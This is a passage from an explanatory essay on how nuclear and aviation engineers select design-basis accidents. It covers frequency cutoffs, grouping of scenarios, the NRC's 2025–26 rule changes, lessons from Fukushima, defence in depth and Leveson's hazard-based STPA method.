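- Those between once in 10,000 and once in two million plant-years (5 × 10⁻⁷ per plant-year) are *beyond-design-basis events*. The plant still has to meet a dose target for these, but analysts may count on more of its equipment.
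- Rarer sequences stay in the risk assessment, where analysts look for any that are only just below the cutoff and would do much more harm.

The guide also has a version of Farmer's line, with the radiation dose at the site boundary in place of curies of iodine, and it shows that the industry had settled on nearly the same trade-off more than fifty years later. The target allows a dose of 1 rem once in 100 plant-years, 25 rem once in 10,000, and 750 rem, which would probably kill anyone who wasn't treated, once in two million. An event that gives 25 rem therefore has to be 100 times rarer than one that gives 1 rem, where Farmer's slope would require 125 times. An event that gives 750 rem has to be 200 times rarer than one that gives 25 rem, where his slope would require 164.

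The band a small leak falls into depends on which systems fail after it. If the high-pressure pumps work, the leak is a design-basis event. If they fail and the low-pressure system prevents core damage, the sequence is a beyond-design-basis event. Core damage, at once in 20 million years, falls below the lowest cutoff. But the shared test gauge raises its frequency to once in 960,000 years, which is above that cutoff. Whether designers have to provide for this accident therefore depends on whether the analyst noticed that the plant has only one gauge.

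The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, in its *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014), applies the cutoff to the fault that starts an accident rather than to the whole sequence. The design basis can leave out faults inside the plant that occur less than about once in 100,000 years. For floods, earthquakes and other natural hazards, the cutoff is once in 10,000 years, on a deliberately pessimistic estimate. Records of natural hazards are seldom long enough to support estimates for rarer events, so the regulator also asks what happens just beyond the limit, in case a slightly larger flood would do far more damage.

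British designers have dose targets too. For someone off the site, the basic limit is 1 millisievert (0.1 rem) for initiating faults that occur more than once in 1,000 years, 10 millisieverts for those that occur between once in 1,000 years and once in 10,000 years, and 100 millisieverts for rarer faults still within the design basis.

The American and British figures are therefore not directly comparable. A sequence that happens once in a million years may begin with a fault that happens every ten years, followed by several failures of safety equipment. The British cutoff brings that fault into the design basis because it occurs often, while NEI 18-04 puts the whole sequence beyond the design basis. Someone who quotes "one in 100,000" or "one in two million" has to say which event happens at that rate, and whether the figure covers one scenario or all of them.

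### One in a billion flight hours

Civil aviation has the best-known cutoff. A *failure condition* is the effect of one or more failures on an aeroplane, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever caused it. It is catastrophic if it would kill many people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. American and European regulators allow each catastrophic failure condition to occur, on average, no more than once in a billion flight hours.

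The figure comes from a short calculation that regulators give in their guidance. When they made it, airliners had a serious accident about once in every million flight hours, and failures of the aeroplane's systems caused about one in ten of those accidents. New designs ought to do no worse, which set a limit for all system failures together of one in ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the limit equally among them:

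(1/1,000,000 per hour × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour.

The number 100 was arbitrary. A modern airliner with 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have ten times as many accidents from system failures as the regulators intended. In practice, most conditions on most aeroplanes are much rarer than the limit allows, and accident rates have fallen substantially since the regulators made the calculation.

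The limit looks far stricter than the NRC's core damage benchmark mostly because it applies to each failure condition per flight hour, while the benchmark applies to a whole reactor per year. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, with 100 conditions all exactly at the limit, would have about three catastrophic system failures in 10,000 years. The benchmark allows a reactor one damaged core in the same time.

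Regulators also describe the limit in words, as a condition so unlikely that nobody expects it to occur in the entire life of all aeroplanes of one type. This description fits a small fleet better than a large one. If 5,000 aircraft fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they accumulate 450 million hours, and a given condition at the limit has about a 36% chance of occurring at least once.

Aviation has its own severity scale, and each step down allows a failure condition to occur a hundred times as often. A *hazardous* condition, which might kill or seriously injure a few people aboard, may occur at most once in ten million flight hours. A *major* one, which significantly reduces the margin of safety or adds substantially to the crew's work, may occur at most once in 100,000.

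Besides meeting the frequency limit, a design must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is. If one jammed valve could put an aeroplane into an unrecoverable dive, the design is unacceptable, even if the manufacturer calculates that the valve would jam only once in a trillion hours. European rules have included this requirement for about two decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration had long asked for it in guidance and added it to its regulations in 2024.

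Like the single-failure criterion for reactors, this rule is odd if only frequency matters, and it is again justified by what people can demonstrate. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can test one valve long enough to verify the claim. But if two independent systems each fail once in about 32,000 hours, the chance of both failing during the same one-hour flight is about one in a billion. An airline can measure a rate of once in 32,000 hours. The claim then depends on the two systems being independent, which engineers can examine by looking for shared wiring, fluid and maintenance.

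So even an industry committed to numerical limits keeps a rule that applies regardless of probability, in case its estimates are wrong. Both rules mainly address parts that break. Mistakes in software and in designers' assumptions, such as those behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, need other methods.

### What counts as one scenario

A cutoff means little without a rule for how to count scenarios. If a reactor has 1,000 welds in its main cooling pipes and each breaks once in ten million years, one of them will break about once in 10,000 years, which is often enough to matter under any of the nuclear rules. But if an analyst lists each weld as a separate scenario, each scenario falls below both the British cutoff of once in 100,000 years and NEI 18-04's cutoff of once in two million years. The design basis then excludes this whole class of accident, even though the pipes are as likely to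 break as before.

This can happen without anyone cheating. A careful analyst might have good reasons to distinguish breaks by location, by the power level at the time and by which pump was out for repair. Each distinction makes the individual scenarios rarer, so without a rule for grouping them, a more detailed study would make the same plant look safer.

The usual remedy is to group scenarios that require the same response from the plant, add up their frequencies, and assign the group the consequences of its worst member. All 1,000 weld breaks require the same pumps, so they form one scenario that happens once in 10,000 years. NEI 18-04 applies its bands to "families" of sequences with a similar start, plant response and release. In aviation, much of the grouping follows from the definition of a failure condition, which covers every cause of the same effect, so an engineer who finds 50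 ways to lose pitch control has to add up their probabilities.

Grouping failures too broadly can also mislead. Suppose 999 of the welds are inside the containment and one is outside it, where a break would release a hundred times as much radioactive material. If the analyst puts them all in one group, the very large release appears to happen once in 10,000 years, and the owner may spend heavily on the wrong pipes. The outside weld should have its own scenario. Splitting a group is reasonable when the harm or the required response differs, but not when the only difference is which of many similar parts broke.

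Someone still has to judge what counts as similar, so regulators need a further safeguard. They can limit the total frequency, as the core damage benchmark does, because dividing a scenario into 1,000 pieces leaves the total unchanged. Kaplan and Garrick's curve also works this way, since it adds up the likelihoods of separate accidents. Farmer's line can be applied to such a curve or to separate accidents. If it is applied only to separate accidents, an applicant could keep each one below the line and still have an unsafe plant because there are so many of them.

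A limit on the total isn't enough either, because a designer can't use it to decide which accident to size the pump for. A workable system therefore needs both the limit and a list of groups, with a stated reason for each division.

### The American changes of 2025 and 2026

American regulators are now basing more of their rules on numerical cutoffs, prompted by Executive Order 14300. The May 2025 order called for data-backed thresholds and told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. Several of the resulting rules change how designers choose the accidents a reactor must withstand.

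On 25 March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, a voluntary route to a licence for new kinds of reactor. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that PRA mainly supplements other analysis under the older rules, but is central under Part 53 to classifying safety equipment and planning for emergencies and security. Applicants propose their own measures of overall risk and the targets for them. This suits designers of reactors without water coolant or large pipes. But it also lets applicants help set the standard they must meet, so much depends on how rigorously the NRC's reviewers question their proposals. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), written while the rule was being drafted, acknowledges that such measures can't establish adequate protection by themselves and must be combined with other safety limits.

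For very small reactors, the NRC has proposed a method closer to that of the 1950s. According to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, an applicant would qualify for a simpler process partly by showing that an accident would give a dose of no more than 1 rem at the site boundary. The proposal would also limit nuclear fuel material to ten tonnes. To calculate the dose, the applicant could assume either a pessimistic "maximum hypothetical accident" or a "maximum credible accident" without physically unrealistic assumptions. If even the worst case does little harm, nobody has to estimate how rare it is, so the argument over frequencies matters for reactors too large to pass this test.

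The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* gives the reasoning behind the broadest change, the licensing proposal of July 2026. Current regulations use the term "design basis event" to decide which equipment needs the strictest treatment, but give no general criteria for choosing the events. Reviewers have relied on a standard list written for large water-cooled reactors, which fits other designs badly. The proposal would add new definitions, and a draft guide, DG-1454, would contain the thresholds for sorting events into groups. Future applicants would have to use the new definitions, and existing plants could choose to.

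Slides that the NRC showed at a public meeting on 5 August describe a different treatment for each group. Analysts would still use the traditional pessimistic methods for design-basis events. For beyond-design-basis events, they could assume realistic conditions, with all equipment working unless the initiating event had disabled it. They would also have to evaluate the main uncertainties and any "cliff-edge effects", where a slightly worse event does far more damage. The remaining events would receive no regulatory treatment unless a regulation specifically required it.

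The thresholds would apply mainly to the frequency of initiating events. The NRC considered applying them to whole accident sequences, as NEI 18-04 does, but applicants would then normally have to carry out a full risk assessment, which the older licensing rules don't require. Using initiating events is simpler, but some of the most important accidents start with common events and become serious only because safety systems fail. A *station blackout*, for example, may begin with an ordinary loss of grid power and continue with the failure of every emergency generator. A cutoff on initiating events doesn't specify how many failed generators to assume. The NRC already has separate rules for station blackouts and for failures of the shutdown system, and the proposal would leave them in place. It added those rules after operating experience and risk studies had revealed the gaps, so there may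 be other accidents of this type that no rule covers yet.

The proposal would also change the status of the largest pipe break. Owners of water-cooled reactors could choose new cooling requirements under which only breaks up to a "transition" size are design-basis accidents. For existing pressurized-water reactors, the transition size would normally be that of the largest pipe apart from the main coolant pipes. A complete break of a main coolant pipe, the standard design-basis accident for decades, would then be a beyond-design-basis accident at any plant that adopted these requirements. Owners would have to inspect a sample of the welds in the larger pipes and run leak-detection equipment. Rasmussen's finding that the largest breaks contribute little to the risk supports this change. But designing for smaller breaks may leave plants with less spare capacity for accidents that nobody has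 listed.

Supporters think the old approach wastes effort. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the proposal would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to Power Magazine, and that the agency should not force new technologies into frameworks that no longer suit them. The NRC expects the whole package, which covers much more than accident selection, to save industry and the agency $1.86 billion before discounting. There is also a safety argument, because months spent on an accident that will never happen leave engineers less time to study plausible ones.

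The best-known critics have concentrated on companion proposals. In the Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026), Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that a proposed radiation rule, which drops the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money. His organisation also said that proposed changes to security standards would weaken protection against terrorists. These objections bear on the motive for setting frequency thresholds, since a threshold chosen to cut costs may differ from one chosen to limit harm, but they don't show that such thresholds are a mistake.

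The licensing proposal also raises concerns. The NRC says that some events could drop out of consideration as "non-credible", and its draft guide would use qualitative criteria alongside frequencies, so the judgment that Farmer wanted to replace would partly remain. The same package would let developers put reactors in more densely populated areas if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. The AEC had relied on distance partly in case its reviewers misjudged which accidents were credible. Allowing reactors closer to people while narrowing the list of accidents would therefore make the public more dependent on the frequency estimates. However, applicants would still have to calculate the effects of a substantial release of fission products, so the plant would keep some protection that does not depend on foreseeing how an accident starts.

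Reviewers will also need the experience to challenge an applicant's figures, because finding a missing branch in an event tree takes more skill than spotting a missing pump in a drawing. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported that the NRC had lost staff and faced further cuts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the most senior and experienced people were the ones leaving.

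The proposal is not yet law. The NRC published it in the Federal Register on 16 July 2026, took comments until 31 August and estimated that it would publish the final rule in December 2026.

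## Preparing for accidents beyond the design basis

Reviewers produce a list of accidents whether they choose them by judgment or by frequency. Engineers who hold the third position keep the list but assume it has errors nobody has found, so they also want equipment and plans that would help in accidents it leaves out.

Engineers can prepare for accidents beyond the design basis because accidents differ much more in their causes than in what the plant needs afterwards. A reactor accident can begin in countless ways, but in nearly all of them someone has to stop the chain reaction, keep the fuel under water and keep the radioactive material inside the building. A trailer-mounted pump with its own engine can cool the fuel after a flood, a fire or a fault that no analyst imagined, so its owner doesn't need to know in advance which of these will happen.

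The case for preparing for accidents beyond the design basis gets stronger as the design basis improves, because if a plant can survive every accident on its list, nearly all the remaining danger comes from accidents that aren't on it. The NRC's *Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing Plants* (1985) reported that the agency's staff already saw accidents beyond the design basis as the major risk to the public from reactor accidents. Even so, the commissioners saw no need for immediate new rules for existing plants. Risk studies had exposed weaknesses peculiar to individual plants, and owners had generally been able to fix them with cheap changes, though such fixes depend on somebody finding the weakness and taking it seriously.

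### Fukushima's design wave

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) planned the Fukushima Daiichi plant in the 1960s, it allowed for a tsunami of about 3.1 metres, the highest water level on record at a nearby port, caused by a 1960 earthquake in Chile. The site was a bluff about 35 metres high, and TEPCO cut it down so that the first four reactors stood 10 metres above the sea.

In 2002 TEPCO voluntarily reassessed the design tsunami using a new method from Japan's civil engineering society. The resulting height was 5.7 metres according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima faced 14-metre tsunami*, and 5.4 to 6.1 metres according to TEPCO. Japan's nuclear regulator did not review the reassessment.

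In the same year, a government earthquake research body warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the ocean trench off that coast. TEPCO's engineers modelled such an earthquake in 2008 and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant, though TEPCO describes the calculation as preliminary. Its managers asked the civil engineering society to study the question further and built no new defences in the meantime. The company told the regulator about the result on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

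TEPCO could argue for waiting because its engineers had assumed an earthquake on a stretch of the trench where no one had recorded a comparable one, and specialists disagreed about whether one could happen there. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence, partly because the judges doubted that the warning was reliable enough to have obliged the executives to shut the plant. But according to the International Business Times, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, criticised TEPCO in its final report for not acting on the warnings.

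Further study was a reasonable response to a disputed scenario, but it left the old design height in force for three years. If engineers design only for scenarios accepted as credible, they leave the plant as unprepared for a disputed scenario as if they had decided to exclude it.

The United States has had similar trouble. US regulations tell designers to consider the most severe natural events on record near a site and to add a margin because the record is limited. But Legal Planet's *Going Beyond the “Design-Basis Event”* describes how the planners of New Orleans's flood defences excluded some historic hurricanes as outliers. A designer who excludes the worst event on record as an outlier may comply with such a rule on paper while discarding the most useful evidence.

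### One flood, several layers

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The three running reactors shut down as designed, and the emergency diesel generators started. A tsunami struck about 50 minutes later. The NRC's *Mitigation of beyond design basis events* (2019) gives its height as more than 14 metres.

The flood wrecked the shoreline seawater pumps that removed heat from the reactors. It also disabled most of the generators, many of which were in basements. Two generators on a higher floor stayed dry but were useless because the water had reached their switchboards. At reactors 1 and 2, the flood disabled the batteries too, so operators lost their lights and gauges. They took batteries out of cars to get some readings back.

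The later layers began to fail too. Crews trying to relieve the pressure in the containments had to open valves by hand, in darkness and high radiation. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel leaked into the reactor buildings and exploded, and the first explosion damaged hoses and cables that workers had laid for the neighbouring reactors. Reactor 4 had no fuel, but its building also exploded because hydrogen from reactor 3 had flowed in through a shared exhaust pipe. The off-site emergency centre, about five kilometres away, lost power and communications, and its staff eventually left. Three cores melted, and roughly 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

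The plant could easily have survived the failure of any one generator, as the single-failure criterion requires, but not the loss of nearly all of them to a common cause. The earthquake and flood had also damaged the roads and communications needed to bring in outside help.

Two other plants on the same coast help show what would have made a difference. At Fukushima Daini, ten kilometres from Fukushima Daiichi, the wave far exceeded the design height of 5.2 metres, and three of the four reactors lost their normal cooling. But one power line from the grid still worked, and workers saved all the reactors by laying about nine kilometres of temporary cable in roughly a day. At Onagawa, further north, another company had originally expected a tsunami of only about 3 metres but had built the plant nearly 15 metres above the sea. The wave there was about 13 metres high, and the extra height protected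 the plant even though the original estimate was about as wrong as Fukushima Daiichi's.

### The levels of defence

Nuclear engineers usually describe defence in depth as five levels. Each is there in case the one before it fails. The IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, a 2024 guide for designers of new water-cooled plants, maps them onto the conditions a plant may be in:

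| Level | Purpose | Condition of the plant | Main means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Normal operation | Sound design and construction |
| 2 | Stop a fault from becoming an accident | Anticipated operational occurrences | Control and protection systems |
| 3 | Keep an accident from melting the core | Design-basis accidents and, in some countries, worse accidents with the fuel still largely intact | Safety systems and, for the worse accidents, extra equipment |
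| 4 | Limit the harm from a melted core | Core melting | Equipment that protects the containment |
| 5 | Protect people from a release | Significant release of radioactive material | Evacuation and other emergency measures |

*Design extension conditions* are the accidents in the table that are worse than design-basis accidents, or involve more failures, but that the designer must still provide for. The IAEA introduced the term into its main design standard for nuclear plants in 2012 and revised the standard in 2016. Some countries put all these conditions at level 4, because the rules for analysing them differ from those for design-basis accidents. Others put the conditions that leave the fuel largely intact at level 3, because the aim is still to prevent a meltdown.

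Design extension conditions usually include station blackouts and faults after which the reactor fails to shut down. The old design basis largely left out such accidents because designers normally assumed only one further failure after the initial fault.

Designers may analyse design extension conditions with realistic assumptions. Suppose a plant's backup pump can deliver 100 litres of water a second. An analyst who assumes the highest possible heat from the fuel, the warmest cooling water and the worst instrument errors all at once might calculate that the core needs 120 litres a second. With the most likely values, it might need only 80. The pump would then be adequate for a design extension condition but not for a design-basis accident.

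Using realistic assumptions for these accidents lowers the standard in one sense, and the IAEA also lets designers put the equipment in a lower safety class. But if regulators demanded pessimistic assumptions for every unlikely accident, owners might have to install very expensive equipment or argue that the accident was not credible. Pessimistic calculations can also mislead operators, who need to know how long they really have before the fuel overheats. A realistic calculation leaves less room for mistakes, however, so the IAEA still wants designers to show that a slightly worse accident would not be disastrous.

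The IAEA asks designers to choose a few representative core-melt accidents that bound the others. This applies the method of the 1950s to the containment, where it had worked at Three Mile Island.

### Practical elimination

Some accidents would overwhelm all the levels of defense inside the plant. The IAEA says designers must "practically eliminate" any sequence of events that could cause an early or large radioactive release. A release is early if people outside need protection but can't get it in time, and large if limited measures, such as a short local evacuation, would not be enough to protect them. Designers can meet this requirement by making the sequence physically impossible or by showing "with a high level of confidence" that it is extremely unlikely.

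For example, a pool of used fuel usually sits outside the main containment. If the water drained away and the fuel melted, little would stop radioactive material from reaching the public. The IAEA therefore asks designers to make sure that the fuel stays covered with water, rather than to plan for melted fuel in the pool.

Practical elimination resembles the old practice of leaving vessel rupture off the list of design-basis accidents, which an AEC reviewer could do simply by calling a rupture "not credible". But a designer who claims practical elimination has to identify the accident sequence, explain what prevents it and document the evidence. Emergency planning also has to continue in case the claim is wrong.

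Even an accident ruled out as physically impossible can happen. The containments at Fukushima Daiichi held nitrogen instead of air, so hydrogen could not burn inside them. But the hydrogen leaked into the surrounding buildings, which were full of air, and exploded there. The designers' reasoning was correct only for the containments, where they expected the hydrogen to stay.

Engineers who choose to show that a sequence is extremely unlikely again face the problem of estimating rare frequencies, this time for the worst accidents. The IAEA's design standard gives no numerical threshold for "extremely unlikely" or for a large release, and countries interpret both terms differently.

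### Cliff edges

Fukushima Daiichi had a cliff edge at about 10 metres, the ground level of its first four reactors, where a slightly higher wave would do far more damage. A 9-metre wave would have wrecked the pumps on the shore but left the switchboards and batteries dry, while an 11-metre wave could have flooded those too. An analyst who checks only whether the plant can withstand a 5.7-metre wave will miss the cliff edge.

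After the accident, the European Union, with Switzerland and Ukraine, ran "stress tests" to look for such edges. Operators had to assume ever larger earthquakes and floods until something essential failed. They also had to assume that the plant lost the grid, then its generators, and then the river or sea that cooled it, however unlikely each loss was. For these losses, they had to calculate how long the fuel would survive. The European Commission reported in 2012 that at four reactors, operators would have less than an hour to restore the safety functions after losing all power or the means of removing heat.

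A result like that is useful even if nobody knows how often the power will fail. The remedy may be as cheap as a watertight door or a switchboard one floor higher. According to IAEA (2024) training slides, the equipment that ultimately prevents early or large releases now needs a margin against hazards worse than the design-basis ones.

### The American rule

The NRC set up a task force within weeks of the accident. Its members concluded that American plants posed no imminent risk, but that explicit requirements for events beyond the design basis would strengthen defence in depth. They argued that plants could face such events because of extraordinary circumstances or "limited knowledge of the possibilities".

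In March 2012 the NRC ordered every American plant to be able to cope indefinitely without its installed sources of alternating current. Under the industry's three-stage plan, operators first use whatever still works, such as batteries and pumps that run on steam from the reactor. They then connect portable pumps and generators kept at the site. Finally, trucks or aircraft bring more equipment from depots in Memphis and Phoenix.

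The NRC turned this order, and another requiring water gauges for fuel pools, into a permanent rule in 2019. The text in force in July 2026, reproduced in eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, requires owners to assume that a natural event has cut off all alternating current and the plant's normal access to the water that carries away its heat. They must have ways to cool the core and the fuel pool and to protect the containment. The rule covers floods, earthquakes and storms because it specifies what the plant has lost but not what kind of natural event caused the loss.

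It also has a large gap, because owners have to give the portable equipment reasonable protection only against natural events as large as those in the plant's design basis. If a plant's design flood is 6 metres, its owner could comply by keeping the emergency pumps in a shed 7 metres above the sea, where a 14-metre wave would destroy them along with everything else.

Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events* reported that the commissioners approved the rule by three votes to two. The NRC's staff had wanted to require owners to use updated estimates of floods and earthquakes, and the two dissenters objected when the majority dropped that requirement. The majority preferred to deal with the new estimates plant by plant, and the NRC had already asked owners to reassess their hazards. The distant depots also help, since one flood is unlikely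 to reach both the plant and the depot in Tennessee. Until the trucks arrive, though, operators must manage with whatever equipment has survived.

### Moving the boundary

Critics can say that adding a category just moves the boundary. An IAEA slide, for example, labels the new category an "extended" design basis and shows another region, "beyond design basis", outside it. *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* proposes a similar category, in which the NRC would limit the consequences of accidents that cause a release more often than once in a million years. Nourbakhsh, who advised an NRC safety committee but was giving his own views in the paper, argues that this would be consistent with how reviewers had used the word "credible". It would still be a cutoff, and an analyst could still put an accident on the wrong side of it.

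The process can repeat, as it did at Japan's Hamaoka nuclear plant. After Fukushima, its owner planned an 18-metre tsunami wall. In 2012 a government panel estimated that waves there could reach 19 metres, and the owner decided to raise the wall to 22 metres.

The objection is right about walls but weaker for the portable pump. A wall does little once the water is well above it, but the pump can help in accidents of any size if it survives and someone can connect it. It still needs a usable road, a hose that fits and enough time. If a main coolant pipe breaks completely, the fuel can overheat within minutes, long before a crew could bring the pump out. At Fukushima, workers did inject water with fire engines, but much of it ran off through side pipes before reaching the fuel. Portable equipment makes a plant less dependent on the list, mainly in slow accidents, and works best if people have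 planned and practised with it.

Regulators could also use the new category to relax old requirements. After 2011 they used it to cover accidents that the design basis had missed, but under the NRC's 2026 licensing proposal, the largest pipe break could move out of the design basis and into this category. The IAEA warns against treating extra levels of defence as a reason to weaken the others, because doing so rearranges the protection without increasing it.

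### Layers with a shared cause

Defence in depth is most convincing when the layers fail independently. A flood that reaches all of them removes that independence, and adding another layer in the same basement wouldn't help.

The IAEA concedes that full independence may be difficult to achieve, and its standard requires independence only "as far as is practicable". Even separate equipment shares a site, a maintenance department and a crew. The IAEA's guide also allows some deliberate sharing. For example, designers may use a power supply intended for use after the core melts to prevent it from melting, provided the supply would still be available for its original purpose.

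Engineers who defend the approach reply that they can look for shared causes without predicting a particular accident. They can put generators at different heights, cool some with air and others with water, and keep spare equipment far away. At Fukushima Daiichi, one air-cooled generator at reactor 6 kept working, and operators used it to save reactors 5 and 6. The difference in cooling helped without anyone having to foresee a 14-metre wave. But the other air-cooled generators could not supply power because their switchboards had flooded, so engineers also have to check the cables and panels that each layer depends on.

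### How much to spend

An owner has met the design basis once the plant can survive the listed accidents. Preparation for unlisted accidents has no such endpoint, because the owner could always buy another pump. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, making a similar complaint about the rule that radiation doses must be as low as reasonably achievable, which he called "an expectation that's open ended".

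The European Commission estimated that improvements after the stress tests would cost 10 to 25 billion euros. The NRC estimated that its 2019 rule would cost only about $110,000 per site, because owners had already done most of the work under the 2012 orders.

Cost-benefit analysis is the obvious way to set a limit, but it needs the number that is missing. Suppose that portable equipment costs $10 million and would prevent an accident costing $100 billion. It is worth buying if it lowers the chance of that accident, over the plant's remaining life, by at least

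$10 million ÷ $100 billion = 1/10,000.

If we know only that the reduction lies between one in 1,000 and one in a million, the equipment could be worth anywhere from ten times its price to a hundredth of it.

Under American law, Nourbakhsh explains, the NRC ignores cost when it decides what "adequate protection" of the public requires, but may weigh costs for anything beyond that. The NRC issued its 2012 order on portable equipment under adequate protection, so it didn't have to show that the benefits exceeded the costs. But "adequate" has no formal definition, and the courts leave its meaning to the NRC's judgment. Nourbakhsh suggests relying on risk calculations where the uncertainty and the stakes are low, and on defence in depth where both are high. This helps engineers decide where to add layers of defence, but not how many to add.

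In practice, an owner can judge roughly when to stop adding protection by looking at what the plant needs. Once there is a separate way to provide power, water and containment, another pump adds much less than the first, and the money may do more good if spent on training the people who have to connect the equipment. The IAEA also lets designers use fewer or weaker layers of protection for sources that hold less radioactive material or are less able to spread it. The owner of a small store of radioactive material can therefore stop much sooner than the owner of a power reactor, even if neither knows how often an accident will happen.

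## Choosing scenarios by hazard instead of likelihood

Designing for the worst credible accident, setting frequency cutoffs and buying pumps for unlisted accidents all rely on likelihood, at some point, to decide how much attention a scenario gets. Engineers who hold the fourth position think likelihood estimates for new, complex systems are too weak to justify removing a scenario. They start from unacceptable losses and ask what designers must control to prevent them.

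### The case against estimating

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has made the fullest case for choosing scenarios by hazard instead of likelihood. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how a manufacturer of lithium-ion aircraft batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks on Boeing 787s, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If the calculation had been right, the chance of two such failures in that time would have been at most about 1 in 20,000.

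Leveson gives reasons to expect more bad estimates, although one alone doesn't discredit the rest. At the start of a project, engineers have to decide which dangers to study before there is a design whose failure rates they could estimate. Records from older systems help only if the new one is similar, and Leveson points out in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* that people usually build a new system because the existing ones are no longer good enough.

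Engineers can count how often valves wear out and fail, but software can cause an accident while doing exactly what its programmers intended. The most likely explanation for the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is that its legs jolted as they unfolded, which produced a false touchdown signal, and the software shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. No part had broken, so a second computer running the same program would have shut them off too.

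Leveson argues that when people have no data on an event, they tend to judge it unlikely if they can't easily think of a cause, a tendency psychologists have documented. If reviewers then drop the event, nobody looks for the cause, and the mistake goes uncorrected. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical company whose engineers had decided in the 1970s that a certain catalyst was inert. Its composition changed over the years, and two of the company's plants had explosions related to it. The designers of a new plant still treated the catalyst as inert and left it out of their risk assessment, and that plant later had a serious accident too.

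### STPA on an aircraft's brakes

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a matter of keeping a system under control, whether or not any part fails. Engineers have used it on helicopters, ships and factory robots, and some researchers have applied it to AI. Leveson and Thomas demonstrate it on the wheel brakes of an airliner, which has a computer that can brake automatically after landing:

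1. List the losses. The people with a stake in the system decide what they can't accept, in this case deaths, injuries and damage to the aircraft.
2. List the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. One is that an aircraft on the ground comes too close to other objects. A more specific version is that it slows down too little after landing. Reversing this gives a constraint: the aircraft must slow at a stated rate within a stated number of seconds.
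3. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The pilots set the brake computer and can also brake by hand. The computer sends commands to the brakes, and it receives the wheel speeds and a signal from switches that detect weight on the wheels.
4. Find the unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, because it comes when it shouldn't, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon. The computer might fail to brake after landing, brake during takeoff, brake too late, or release the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.
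5. Find the causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. If the computer doesn't brake after landing, it may have lost power. But it may also be working properly and register the aircraft as still airborne, because the wheels are sliding on a film of water and hardly turning. Or it may register the aircraft as already stopped, because the wheel speed briefly reads zero while the anti-skid system is working. The analyst also looks for ways in which a correct command could have no effect, such as low hydraulic pressure.

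The designer can then turn each scenario into a requirement. The false zero, for example, means that the computer must not treat wheel speed alone as proof that the aircraft has stopped. The analysis uses numbers, such as times and deceleration rates, but no probabilities.

An analyst must also keep the missing brake command in the analysis even though the pilots can brake by hand. In an event tree, the manual backup would reduce the frequency of the accident, perhaps to below a cutoff. Leveson and Thomas keep the scenario because the backup might not work, and because nobody would deliberately build a computer that failed to brake.

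The same kind of logic caused an accident in Moscow in 2012. A Tupolev airliner had thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow an aircraft. To prevent them from deploying in flight, they were designed to deploy only when switches registered weight on the wheels. The airliner touched down softly in a crosswind, the switches did not register weight, and the reversers did not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high power, which drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment.

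### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. The older methods include fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each part could fail and traces the effects. But they mainly cite presentations at STPA workshops as support, and Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, says that scientific comparisons are only beginning.

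In the closest comparison, Leveson's group applied STPA to the wheel brake example in ARP 4761, the aviation industry's guide to safety assessment, which uses both fault trees and FMEA. According to *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), STPA identified hazards that the ARP 4761 process had omitted, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations. The standard process produces requirements such as a limit of fewer than five total losses of wheel braking in ten million landings or rejected takeoffs. An analysis that concentrates on failed parts can easily miss a wet-runway scenario in which every part works as designed.

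The experiment was more independent. Twenty-one students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They found more software safety requirements with STPA, but beginners took longer to use it, which counts against the claim that STPA is cheaper. Results from students doing small exercises are also only weak evidence about experienced engineers analyzing a whole aircraft.

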